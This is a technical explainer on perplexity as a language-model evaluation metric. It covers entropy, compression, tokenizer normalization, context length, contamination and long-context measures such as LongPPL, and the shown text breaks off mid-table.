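# Perplexity as an evaluation metric for language models

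## What perplexity is and what it measures

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. To find its perplexity, a researcher runs the model on a text it was not trained on, records the probability it gave to each word that actually followed, averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and takes the exponential of that average. The result is at least 1, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

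Speech recognition researchers at IBM introduced perplexity in the 1970s, and it remains the usual way to score a language model without testing it on a practical task. Developers also train large language models by minimizing the logarithm of perplexity. A falling perplexity means that a model is getting better at predicting the text it is scored on, but not necessarily that its knowledge, writing or reasoning is improving.

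### How a model scores a text

After the words "So long and thanks for", a model might give a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". This example comes from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common English words are usually single tokens, and rarer ones are split into several.

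A chatbot writes by drawing a token from these probabilities, adding it to the text, and computing new probabilities for the next draw. Scoring a text involves no drawing. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, describe the model in this role as a measurement device. It receives the true preceding tokens at every position, and the researcher records the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text continues "So long and thanks for the". The score for the last word is 0.33, even though the model's first choice was "all", and the next prediction is based on the real text, including "the". A bad prediction at one position therefore doesn't affect the next one, which makes scoring a text easier than writing one.

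Multiplying these conditional probabilities together gives the probability of the whole text. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The test text must be held out, meaning the developers did not train the model on it. Jurafsky and Martin warn that if test sentences leak into the training data, the probabilities all come out too high and the perplexity is badly wrong. They also advise against running the same test many times while adjusting a model, since the developer will gradually tune the model to that text even without training on it. Developers usually avoid this by using a second held-out text for day-to-day work and saving the real test set for the end.

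### Surprisal, loss and perplexity

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

$$s_i=-\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. The loss is the average surprisal per token over a text of $N$ tokens:

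$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i$$

The loss $L$ is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is its exponential, $2^{L}$ if the loss is in bits and $e^{L}$ if it is in nats, and both give the same value.

Take a text of four tokens to which a model gave the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal in bits | Surprisal in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0.693 |
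| Second | 0.25 | 2 | 1.386 |
| Third | 0.25 | 2 | 1.386 |
| Fourth | 0.125 | 3 | 2.079 |
| Average | | 2 | 1.386 |

The perplexity is $2^2=4$, or equally $e^{1.386}=4$. It can also be calculated without logarithms, since the four probabilities multiply to 1/256 and the fourth root of 256 is 4. Perplexity is thus the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities. The ordinary mean is 0.28, and its inverse is about 3.6. This is lower than the perplexity because the geometric mean gives more weight to the one token that the model predicted poorly.

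The probability of a text shrinks with every token, so without dividing by $N$, long texts would score worse than short ones. The division also makes perplexity depend on how the text is split into tokens, which limits comparisons between models. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which requires a probability of 1 at every position. There is no upper limit, and a single probability of zero makes the value infinite. This was a problem for older models based on counts of word sequences, because some sequences never appeared in their training data. In practice, neural networks give every token a nonzero probability.

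*Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), an introduction for lay readers, gives two reasons why the field did not settle on the seemingly simpler metric of how often the model's first guess is wrong. First, many applications offer several candidates for the next word, so ranking the right word second may be nearly as good as ranking it first, and any cutoff for an acceptable rank would be arbitrary. Second, early models were wrong so often that their error rates were all too close to 100% to distinguish one model from another.

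### Perplexity as a number of choices

Jelinek and colleagues (1977) proposed perplexity as a measure of how hard a speech recognition task is, and interpreted it as a number of equally likely options. They used counterexamples to show that vocabulary size and branching factor (the number of words that can follow a given word) are misleading measures of difficulty. They considered perplexity a better measure of "equivalent choice", but admitted that it had weaknesses too. In their figures for tasks of the time, IBM-Lasers and CMU-AIX05 had vocabularies of similar size (1,000 and 1,011 words), but their word perplexities were 21.11 and 6.41. A recogniser in effect had about 21 equally likely words to choose from at each step in the first task and about 6 in the second.

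A toy language from Jurafsky and Martin has three words, red, blue and green, and any of them can follow any other. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on every possible text. A second model gives 0.8 to red and 0.1 to each of the others. Its perplexity is 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", although three words are still possible at every step. On "blue blue blue blue red", its perplexity is about 6.6, more than twice the number of words in the language. Perplexity can therefore be described loosely as an "effective number of choices" when the model's probabilities suit the text. When they do not, it also includes a penalty for giving high probability to the wrong words.

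Jelinek and colleagues used perplexity to describe a task, but today it usually describes a model. It can do both because its value depends on both the text and the model, so it can rank texts by difficulty for a given model or rank models on a given text. For example, Jurafsky and Martin compared three simple models, trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, by testing them on 1.5 million other words from the same newspaper. A model that used only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. One that also used the previous word reached 170, and one that used the previous two words reached 109.

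### Entropy and divergence

Some of a model's loss is its own fault and some belongs to the text, because not even a perfect predictor could know every next word. Entropy is the measure of that second part. If a source produces outcome $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

which is the average surprisal of someone who knows the true probabilities. In a race among eight equally good horses the entropy of the result is 3 bits. If the horses' chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64, it falls to 2 bits. In terms of perplexity, the first race is a choice among eight and the second is equivalent to a choice among four.

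Now let a model assign probabilities $q(x)$ to outcomes that really follow $p(x)$. Its expected loss is $-\sum p(x)\log q(x)$. Writing $\log q(x)$ as $\log p(x)-\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$ splits this into two sums:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)=\underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{H(p)}+\underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The first sum is the entropy of the source. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the source, the extra surprisal from using $q$ when $p$ is the true distribution. The divergence is never negative, because it equals $-\sum p\ln(q/p)$, and the inequality $\ln z\le z-1$ for positive $z$ gives $\sum p\ln(q/p)\le\sum(q-p)\le 0$. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. For running text, the same algebra applies at each position, given the words before it, and the loss is the average over positions.

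If the toy language produces red 80% of the time and each of the other two colours 10%, its entropy is 0.92 bits. The model that gives every colour a probability of 1/3 has an expected loss of 1.58 bits. A better model could remove at most 0.66 bits of that loss, because expected loss can't fall below the entropy.

The toy language's entropy is known because someone made the language up, but nobody knows the true $p$ for English. Estimating it by counting what follows each context would require many occurrences of each, and most contexts longer than a few words occur only once. The Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem would let a single very long sample stand in for the whole source, but it assumes that the source's statistics do not change over time. Jurafsky and Martin point out that natural language breaks this assumption, because what comes next can depend on events arbitrarily far back.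 Expected loss is never below entropy, however, so any model's loss gives an estimated upper bound on the entropy of the text, and better models give tighter bounds.

### Attempts to find the floor

The first good estimate of the entropy of English used people as the predictors. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon asked subjects to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, counting the space as a 27th letter. In one trial, the subject was told the right letter after each mistake and moved on to the next, guessing 89 of 129 letters correctly. In another, the subject kept guessing each letter until correct. Of 102 letters, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five.

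A person's guesses have an order but no probabilities, so Shannon could not compute surprisal directly. He instead treated the list of guess numbers (such as 1, 1, 1, 5, 1) as a recoding of the text. An ideal guesser could rebuild the passage from the list, so the list carries the same information, and its statistics are much simpler to handle because most of the numbers are ones. From how often each guess number occurred, Shannon derived an upper and a lower bound on the entropy. When subjects could see about 100 preceding letters, the bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter. Letter frequencies alone leave an uncertainty of 4.03 bits, and statistics over three adjacent letters still leave about 3.1, so most of the predictability of English comes from longer stretches of text. The bounds are rough because they rest on a hundred samples from a single biography of Thomas Jefferson, and because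 the proof of the lower bound assumes an ideal predictor. Shannon had only an approximate calculation to justify applying that bound to human guesses.

Language models output probabilities directly, so bounds of this kind are not needed for the predictor. Zhong and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B on 925 stories from Reddit and found an average of 2.56 nats per token, a perplexity of about 13. At three to four characters per token, that is roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, which is within Shannon's range.

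Despite that agreement, a study of longer contexts makes it doubtful that the floor is close. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the surprisal of the next character falls as a model sees more preceding text. Shannon had thought the curve levelled off at around 100 characters. On ordinary web pages, they found it still falling at about 10,000 characters, near the limit of what they could test, with no sign of a plateau in any of four models. They consider this consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character goes to zero in long enough texts, though the decline is much slower than earlier data suggested. Poems were harder to predict, and their curve did seem to flatten.

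The distinction between entropy and divergence matters here. Poetry may have more entropy than web pages, or models trained mostly on web pages may fit it less well. Scheibner and colleagues say they cannot tell which, and they could not find out from the loss alone, because it is the sum of entropy and divergence. So a perplexity of 13 might be just above the best attainable value or far above it.

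When two models score the same text, the unknown entropy of the text's source contributes equally to both losses and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference in loss therefore estimates the difference in the models' divergence from the source. If the sample is large enough for chance to average out, the model with the lower perplexity is closer to the source.

### Prediction as compression

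Loss in bits is also the number of bits per token that a computer needs to store the text after compressing it with the model.

The technique, called arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one for each possible first token, each as wide as the probability the model gives that token. It keeps the slice for the actual first token, divides that slice in the same way for the second token, and continues to the end of the text. In the example with four tokens, the first step leaves an interval of width 1/2, the second leaves a quarter of that, and the last leaves an interval of width 1/256. Any number inside the final interval identifies the entire text, and writing down such a number takes about $\log_2 256=8$ bits, or 2 bits per token, which matches the loss in the table. The rounding at the end is negligible for long texts.

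To decompress, the receiver runs the same model, cuts the same slices and finds which ones contain the number. Shannon described this arrangement in 1951 with a thought experiment in which someone guesses the letters of a passage and each correctly guessed letter is replaced with a dash. An "identical twin" of the guesser, given the shortened text, would guess right in the same places and could restore the missing letters.

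Lower loss therefore means a smaller file, with no further assumption about what the model has learned. For this reason, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) calls learning to compress well equivalent to language modelling. According to *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), models such as Chinchilla 70B compress text far better than the standard tools gzip and LZMA2. Conversely, *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes how to turn any compressor into a predictor by treating short code lengths as high probabilities.

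This comparison leaves out the size of the model. The receiver needs a copy of the model, and a large one takes up far more space than most texts. *Language Modeling Is Compression* argues that the compressed size should include the model, in which case the best model size depends on how much data there is to compress, and growth beyond that size no longer helps. Loss and perplexity don't account for model size and measure only how well the model predicts.

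### Why the score uses a logarithm

Many other scores also reward a model for putting probability on the right token, but the logarithm has the advantage that the best strategy is to report one's true probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the next word is "of" with a probability of 0.8. If she states 0.8, her expected surprisal is 0.72 bits. If she states 0.99, it rises to 1.34 bits, because her surprisal is 6.6 bits in the one case in five where the word is not "of". If she states 0.5, it is exactly 1 bit. Stating 0.8 minimizes her expected surprisal. If her score were instead the probability she gave to the word that came, where higher is better, she would average 0.68 by stating 0.8 and 0.8 by claiming complete certainty, so she would have a reason to exaggerate. Counting wrong first guesses has a different defect, since it scores 0.51 and 0.99 the same.

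Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score has it because expected loss is entropy plus divergence, as shown above. The forecaster can change only the divergence, which reaches zero only when her stated probabilities equal the true ones. The loss works as a training target for the same reason, since reducing it pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text.

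### Base models and post-training

A base model is one that has had only this kind of training, so it imitates documents. Berkeley CS 288 (2026), a university course, uses translation as an example. Given a plain request to translate a sentence into Chinese, a base model may continue with another such request, since a page with one exercise often has more. To get the translation, the user has to make the prompt look like a web document, for instance a list of English sentences, each followed by its Chinese version, with the last translation left blank.

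Developers therefore add further stages, called post-training, which teach the model to follow instructions and solve tasks. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a typical case. According to Scheibner and colleagues, the institute produced the base model by training it on 4 trillion tokens of text and then on a smaller selected collection. It then made the instruction-following version by training the model further on sample instructions with good answers and on people's or programs' preferences between answers. The final stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's attempts at a task if an automatic check finds them correct.

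None of those later stages trains the model to match the frequencies of ordinary text, so perplexity is most directly informative about base models, though it can be computed for the others too. Scheibner and colleagues used the base version of OLMo 2, but a post-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. With long contexts, Qwen's surprisal was close to that of the other models. Unlike them, it was overconfident, meaning that the uncertainty in its own probabilities was consistently lower than its actual surprisal. The study did not test the base version of Qwen3 8B, so post-training is only one possible cause.

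### What a low perplexity shows

Because entropy cannot be negative, the divergence cannot exceed the expected loss. A perplexity of 4 on a large enough sample therefore means that the model's distribution is, on average, within 2 bits per token of the distribution the text came from, even if the entropy is unknown. A high perplexity does not show that the divergence is large, because a perplexity of 40 may come from a poor model or from a good model tested on unpredictable text.

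A model's perplexity depends on the text used to test it. Jurafsky and Martin built one set of simple models from the works of Shakespeare and another from the *Wall Street Journal*. The sentences the two sets generated had no overlap, and hardly any short phrases in common, although both sources are in English. A model of either kind would have a low perplexity on its own source and be nearly useless for predicting the other. They therefore recommend choosing test text that matches the intended use, such as transcripts of chemistry lectures for a system that will transcribe chemistry lectures, or a wide mixture of sources for a general-purpose model.

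## When two perplexity values can be compared

Two models' perplexity values are comparable only if both models scored the same text, in the same format and with the same amount of preceding context, and neither saw the text in training. The models must also split the text into tokens in the same way, unless the comparison corrects for the difference. Loss figures that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic calculate separately do not show which company's model predicts better unless they meet these conditions.

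### The same text in the same form

The entropy of a text cancels out of a comparison only when both models are tested on that text. If one developer tests on news and another on computer code, the difference between their losses reflects both the quality of the models and the difficulty of the texts.

Small changes to a text also affect whether perplexity values can be compared. WikiText-2, a commonly used test set of Wikipedia articles, comes in a raw version and in one that replaces rare words with a single placeholder, which is much easier to predict than the words it replaces. Removing capitals and punctuation also changes what a model has to predict. Shannon's bounds, for instance, apply to text containing only letters and spaces, so they are only roughly comparable with Llama-3.3-70B's results on ordinary Reddit stories.

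According to Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, documentation from an open model project that began at Stanford University, base models are sensitive to labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" in the test text. Marin's developers prefer neutral formatting unless they are testing conversation. They also record the exact version of each online dataset, because its owner may change it later.

### Correcting for tokenization

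Most families of models have their own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models with different tokenizers score the same 1,000 bytes of text. (Computers store text in bytes, and an ordinary English letter takes one.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Perplexity | 12 | 20 |
| Loss in nats per token | 2.485 | 2.996 |
| Total surprisal in nats | 621 | 599 |
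| Total surprisal in bits | 896 | 864 |
| Bits per byte | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Model B is the better predictor, even though A has the lower perplexity. B's total surprisal is 22 nats lower, so it gave the whole text a probability almost four billion times higher than A did. A's average surprisal per token is lower because its total is divided by 50 more tokens.

Short tokens tend to be easier to predict. Dudy and Bedrick (2020), in *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?*, give the example of "velociraptor", which a model has to predict in several pieces. The later pieces are usually easy to predict from the first ones, but perplexity counts each piece as a full prediction.

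Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total surprisal by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model. For a text of $N$ tokens and $B$ bytes and a loss of $L$ bits per token, it is

$$\text{BPB}=\frac{N}{B}\times L$$

Converting perplexity to bits per byte requires only a count of the bytes, with no further runs of the model. The score can then no longer be read as a number of choices per token. Scores for different languages still aren't comparable, because UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses two bytes for a Russian letter and three for a Hindi one. The same surprisal per letter therefore gives different bits-per-byte scores.

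Tokenizer-normalized perplexity keeps the familiar scale. Taylor and McCoy, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, choose one tokenizer as a reference and spread each model's total surprisal over the number of tokens that the reference produces. If a model uses $n$ tokens and the reference uses $n_{\text{ref}}$, then

$$\text{PPL}_{\text{norm}}=\text{PPL}^{\,n/n_{\text{ref}}}$$

With A's tokenizer as the reference, B's perplexity becomes $20^{200/250}\approx 11$, compared with 12 for A. On a given text, this method always ranks models in the same order as bits per byte, because both divide the total surprisal by a fixed number. The values depend on the reference tokenizer, so they mean little unless the developer names it.

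Taylor and McCoy applied the method to 18 models on WikiText-2, with Llama 3's tokenizer as the reference. The tokenizer of Mistral's Mixtral models produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's. Mixtral 8x7B had a raw perplexity of 4.10, lower than the 4.74 of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Normalization reversed their order because it raised Mixtral's perplexity to 4.99 and Gemma's to only 4.90.

Dudy and Bedrick proposed a similar fix that uses whole words as the common unit. Each word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. This method requires a rule for what counts as a word, which is hard to define for languages written without spaces.

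### The tokenizer's share of the score

Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although researchers often describe it as independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, using untrained models that give every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, such a model has a loss of $\log_2 V$ bits per token. A larger vocabulary increases this loss but also makes tokens longer, so the text contains fewer of them, and the two effects do not cancel. If every token is a single byte, $V$ is 256 and the score is exactly 8 bits per byte. If the vocabulary has 24,000 tokens with an average length of four bytes, the score is about 3.6.

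The advantage comes from the text that developers used to build the tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding, the usual method, repeatedly merges common sequences into single tokens. As a result, even a model that assigns equal probability to every token gives common text a higher probability than gibberish. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models scored lowest on English web pages with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The best size was 504 for Hindi and about 117,000 for Russian. Before any training, the scores for two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each, one of which allows tokens to span several words, differed by 0.88 bits per byte. That difference is about as large as the entire score of model A or B above.

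The verdict on A and B still holds, because bits per byte correctly measures how many bits a model and its tokenizer together need for a text, and B's combination needs fewer. But this does not show that B's network learned more. For example, Marin adopted the Llama 3 tokenizer after an experiment in which it gave better bits per byte than two alternatives. The experiment showed which of the three combinations predicted text best, but that combination is not necessarily the best for other purposes.

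A model that starts with a worse score than another can also finish training with a better one. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared models that predict single bytes with models that use a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Before training, a byte model scores 8 bits per byte, and a model with the larger vocabulary scores about 4 if its tokens average four bytes. After training, the byte models scored lower than larger-vocabulary models with the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). However, the byte models used more computation, and with equal computation the larger-vocabulary models did better.

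Another proposed measure takes the loss of the model under test and subtracts the loss of a model that predicts tokens only from how often each one occurs. Tao and colleagues supported this measure in 2024 with a correlation of 0.989 between it and bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo traced that correlation to model size, since larger models do better on both measures. When they removed the effect of size, the correlation fell to 0.057. The best vocabulary size also differed between the two measures. The subtracted loss was lowest with vocabularies of 10,240 to 48,128 tokens, depending on the model's size, while bits per character was always lowest with the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens.

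Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can have all of three desirable properties:

- only the true distribution of the text gets the best expected score;
- identical predictions get identical scores, whatever the tokenizer;
- untrained models tie.

Suppose the text follows the predictions of an untrained model A, and a second untrained model B uses a different tokenizer. A trained model C with A's tokenizer could copy B's predictions. C scores worse than A by the first property and the same as B by the second, so A and B cannot tie. Bits per byte lacks the third property, that untrained models tie. Subtracting each tokenizer's starting score restores the tie but gives up the second property, and the result then measures how far a model has improved on its starting point.

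### Summing over all tokenizations

A string can usually be cut into tokens in more than one way. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski et al., 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary that contains "a", "b", "c", "ab", "ca" and "cab". The string "cab" can be a single token, "ca" and "b", "c" and "ab", or three separate letters. The model gives each sequence some probability, and the probability of the string is the sum of all four. The usual score counts only the sequence that the tokenizer produces by default, so it makes the model look slightly worse than it is.

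Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argue for using the full sum over tokenizations because it separates the quality of the model from that of the tokenizer. The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so they estimated the sum from 128 tokenizations of each document. Perplexity fell only from 22.62 to 22.56 on English news, which resembled the training text. The drop reached 1.9% on abstracts of scientific papers and 0.9% on German web pages.

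Chirkova and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM with 30 tokenizations per text. The improvement in bits per character was usually below 0.5%, but it reached 2% for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches and 1.3% for BLOOM on Basque. Long, rare words contributed most, because the models spread more probability over different ways of splitting them into tokens. For most comparisons, this correction is not worth dozens of extra runs. The difference in token counts has a larger effect, changing Mixtral's loss per token by 13.8%.

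Vieira, Liu and colleagues take the opposite approach in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025). The model is trained only on default tokenizations, so they treat any probability it assigns to others as wasted and remove it. If a share $Z$ of the model's probability lies on default sequences, dividing the probabilities of those sequences by $Z$ lowers the expected surprisal of a whole string by $-\log Z$. When $Z$ is 90%, the reduction is 0.15 bits per string. Computing the correction exactly takes too much computation in practice, so they also developed approximations and a way to build the restriction into the model.

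### The amount of preceding context

Predictions improve as a model sees more preceding text, so the same model can get different perplexities on the same document. GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time. The quickest way to score a longer text is to cut it into separate blocks of that length, but the model then has almost no context at the start of each block. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* recommends overlapping windows instead. The window moves forward by, for example, 512 tokens. Only the new tokens count towards the score, and each has at least 512 tokens before it. On WikiText-2, this lowered the perplexity of GPT-2 large from 19.44 to 16.44. Moving the window one token at a time would give the model more context, but would require running it once for every token.

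Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Perplexity*, measured the effect of context on newer models, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama 3.2. They used web text in inputs of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens and scored it in two ways. In one, the model could use everything earlier in the input. In the other, they limited it to windows of 1,024 tokens. These are the perplexities for the Qwen models:

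| Model | Input of 1,024 tokens, full context | Input of 8,192 tokens, windows of 1,024 | Input of 8,192 tokens, full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.07 | 13.05 | 10.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.17 | 10.12 | 8.16 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.06 | 10.09 | 8.05 |

Longer context lowered perplexity by about a fifth. The 3-billion-parameter model with 8,192 tokens of context scored close to the model ten times its size with 1,024. The drop was larger when the starting window was very short, with perplexity falling by 57–62% across the models when Cheng and colleagues widened the window from 16 to 1,024 tokens. Perplexity also fell as inputs got longer in versions of a Llama model that store their parameters at lower precision.

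Cheng and colleagues conclude that sliding windows underestimate how well models perform on long texts. This is true of windows that limit the context, as theirs did. Hugging Face's overlapping windows give a model more context than separate blocks would, which lowers its perplexity. A report that mentions only a "sliding window" therefore omits the important detail of how much preceding text the model had for each scored token.

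Even equal windows can contain unequal amounts of text. Going by the token counts for WikiText-2, 1,024 Mixtral tokens cover about as much text as 900 Llama 3 tokens, so a limit in tokens gives Llama more to work with. Bits per byte does not correct for this. (A low average on a long document can also conceal failures at the few tokens that matter most, but that is a separate problem.)

### The choice of test domains

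The loss on a large corpus is an average over all its parts, so a model can do badly on a small part with hardly any effect on the average. Paloma, a benchmark from 2023, addressed this by measuring perplexity on 546 domains (bodies of text with their own source or style), including 100 Reddit communities and 100 programming languages. It sampled the domains evenly and used bits per byte to compare models with different vocabularies.

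The choice of domain can decide which model wins. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* shows the compressed size of various texts as a percentage of their original size, which is proportional to bits per byte. In November 2026 the model with the best average, Gemma 4 31B, reached 3.1% on C++ code but only 9.1% on English fan fiction. Two other models on the leaderboard ranked differently depending on the text:

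| Test text | Marin 32B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 7.79% | 8.36% |
| English Wikipedia | 7.35% | 7.58% |
| English fan fiction | 9.36% | 9.66% |
| C++ code | 3.93% | 3.26% |
| Python code | 5.75% | 4.92% |
| Average of all 14 categories | 7.16% | 6.52% |

Qwen has the better average and also did better on scientific papers, but five of the 14 categories come from the code-sharing site GitHub. Marin would have the better average if only news, English Wikipedia and fan fiction were counted.

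To guide decisions about small experimental models for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI measured bits per byte on the correct answers to test questions instead of accuracy. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that small models often do no better than guessing on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so accuracy cannot show which training data is better. The probability of a correct answer, however, can rise before the model starts getting questions right. The developers left four benchmarks unused until the release so that they could not adjust the model to them.

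Marin's developers compare two models on many small collections of text, each about one or two megabytes when compressed. By default, they score at most 256 documents from each collection and report the difference in bits per byte separately for each collection. This shows them where their model is behind, which a single average could hide.

### Test text in the training data

Suppose a model has a perplexity of 12 on new text, but has memorized a tenth of the tokens in a test set and gives each of them a probability close to 1. Its loss on the test set falls by a tenth, from 2.48 to 2.24 nats, and its perplexity drops to 9.4. A rival model that has a perplexity of 10 and has memorized none of the test set would appear worse, although it predicts new text better.

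Careful developers can still let contaminated data through. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how this happened in a project that publishes its data and code. Towards the end of training, the developers switched to a mix of higher-quality data. They then found contamination from a stored mathematics dataset, cleaned the data and repeated that stage. According to Marin's documentation, web pages and code may also contain passages a model has already seen, so it is best to check where a document came from before treating a surprisingly good score as evidence of ability.

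Uncheatable Eval avoids most leakage by using text published in the past week or two, such as news articles, scientific papers and new code on GitHub. A model that was already public could not have trained on it, though a new page may still copy an old one. The test text has to be replaced constantly, so scores from different months come from different texts. To compare a new model with an old one, a researcher has to run both on the same collection.

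### Masked models and chat models

Perplexity requires a model that predicts each token from the ones before it. BERT instead learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Perplexity is "not well defined" for such models, according to Hugging Face's guide.

Multiplying a masked model's word probabilities does not give the probability of a text, because each word is used to predict the others. Suppose a source produces only "Hong Kong" and "Los Angeles", each half the time. Each name has a probability of 1/2, and so a surprisal of 1 bit. Given "Hong", a perfect masked model assigns "Kong" a probability of 1, and given "Kong", it assigns "Hong" a probability of 1. The product is 1, which is a surprisal of zero. "Los Angeles" also gets 1, so the two results add up to 2, but the probabilities of all possible texts can't add up to more than 1. Dudy and Bedrick avoided this problem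 by briefly training BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to predict each word from earlier words only. This makes a score possible, but it tests the models on a task they weren't originally designed for.

Chat models predict one token after another, so their perplexity is well defined. It is hard to interpret, however, because post-training does not aim to match the word frequencies of ordinary documents. If post-training pushes the probability of a likely word above that word's true frequency, expected surprisal rises even though the model's first choice stays the same.

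Differences in format also make chat models hard to compare with base models. Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers between turns, which a plain web page lacks. If perplexity on such a page rises after post-training, the model may have become worse at predicting ordinary text in general, or the rise may only reflect the missing conversation format. Adding the markers would change the text, so the score would no longer be comparable with a base model's score on the plain page. Uncheatable Eval avoids these problems by testing only base models.

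## How averaging and confidence hide errors

A low perplexity can hide errors in two ways. Perplexity averages over every token in a text, so a serious mistake at one token barely changes the score. Averaging only over the tokens that matter reduces this problem. Perplexity also combines how often a model is right with how confident it is, so a model that is right more often than another can still score worse. Solving this problem requires measuring accuracy separately or correcting the model's probabilities.

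### One wrong token among a thousand

Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains one token that answers a reader's question, such as a contract's end date. If the model's probability for that token falls from 0.9 to 0.001, its surprisal rises by $\ln(0.9/0.001)\approx 6.8$ nats. The average surprisal rises by only 0.0068 nats, and perplexity rises by 0.7%, for example from 10 to 10.07. A model could offset this by slightly raising the probability of each of the other 999 tokens, say from 0.5 to 0.5034.

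Long documents make the problem worse, because nearby text is enough to predict most of their words. But researchers have often used low perplexity on long inputs as evidence that a model can handle them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compared three models built for long inputs and found that their perplexity did not match their results on most tasks, such as answering questions and writing summaries. Llama 2, which can process only 4,096 tokens, had similar perplexity to these models.

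Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, traced the mismatch to particular tokens. They used LongEval, a test in which the prompt lists many named lines, each containing a number, and then asks for the number in one of them. The standard reply repeats the wording of the question before giving the number, so most of its tokens require no memory of the list. Fang and colleagues calculated perplexity separately for the number and for the rest of the reply:

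| Model | Prompt length in tokens | Accuracy | Perplexity on answer tokens | Perplexity on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 2,000 | 100% | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| Yi-6B | 28,000 | 48% | 2.08 | 2.24 |
| CLEX-7B | 2,000 | 82% | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| CLEX-7B | 28,000 | 24% | 2.59 | 2.24 |

Accuracy collapsed on the longer prompts, but perplexity on the other tokens hardly moved.

Perplexity on answer tokens is also easier to interpret, because it can be compared with guessing. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) describes an arithmetic test of Llama-2-7B in which token positions were rescaled so that the model could process longer inputs. With 16,384 tokens of context, rescaling lowered overall perplexity from over 100 to 15.38. Perplexity on the answer tokens was still about 16, worse than the 10 that guessing digits at random would give.

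### LongPPL

Ordinary documents don't come with their answer tokens marked. Fang and colleagues therefore developed LongPPL, which looks for tokens that are much easier to predict with the help of distant text. It works in four steps:

1. A separate model, the evaluator, predicts each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only about the last 4,096 tokens.
2. The difference between the two log-probabilities shows how much the distant text helped. A token passes if the difference is more than 2 nats, meaning that the full text made it at least 7.4 times as likely.
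3. The token must also have a log-probability above −2 given the full text, which is a probability of at least 0.135. This removes tokens that remain hard to predict whatever the context.
4. The model under test predicts the document with the full text available, and only the tokens that passed both checks, called key tokens, count towards its score.

If $K$ is the set of key tokens, the score is

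$$\text{LongPPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i\in K}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

This is the ordinary formula for perplexity with a shorter list of tokens. The following invented probabilities show how the two checks work:

| Token | Evaluator's probability with full text | With recent text only | Difference in nats | Key token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name last mentioned 20 pages earlier | 0.60 | 0.02 | 3.4 | Yes |
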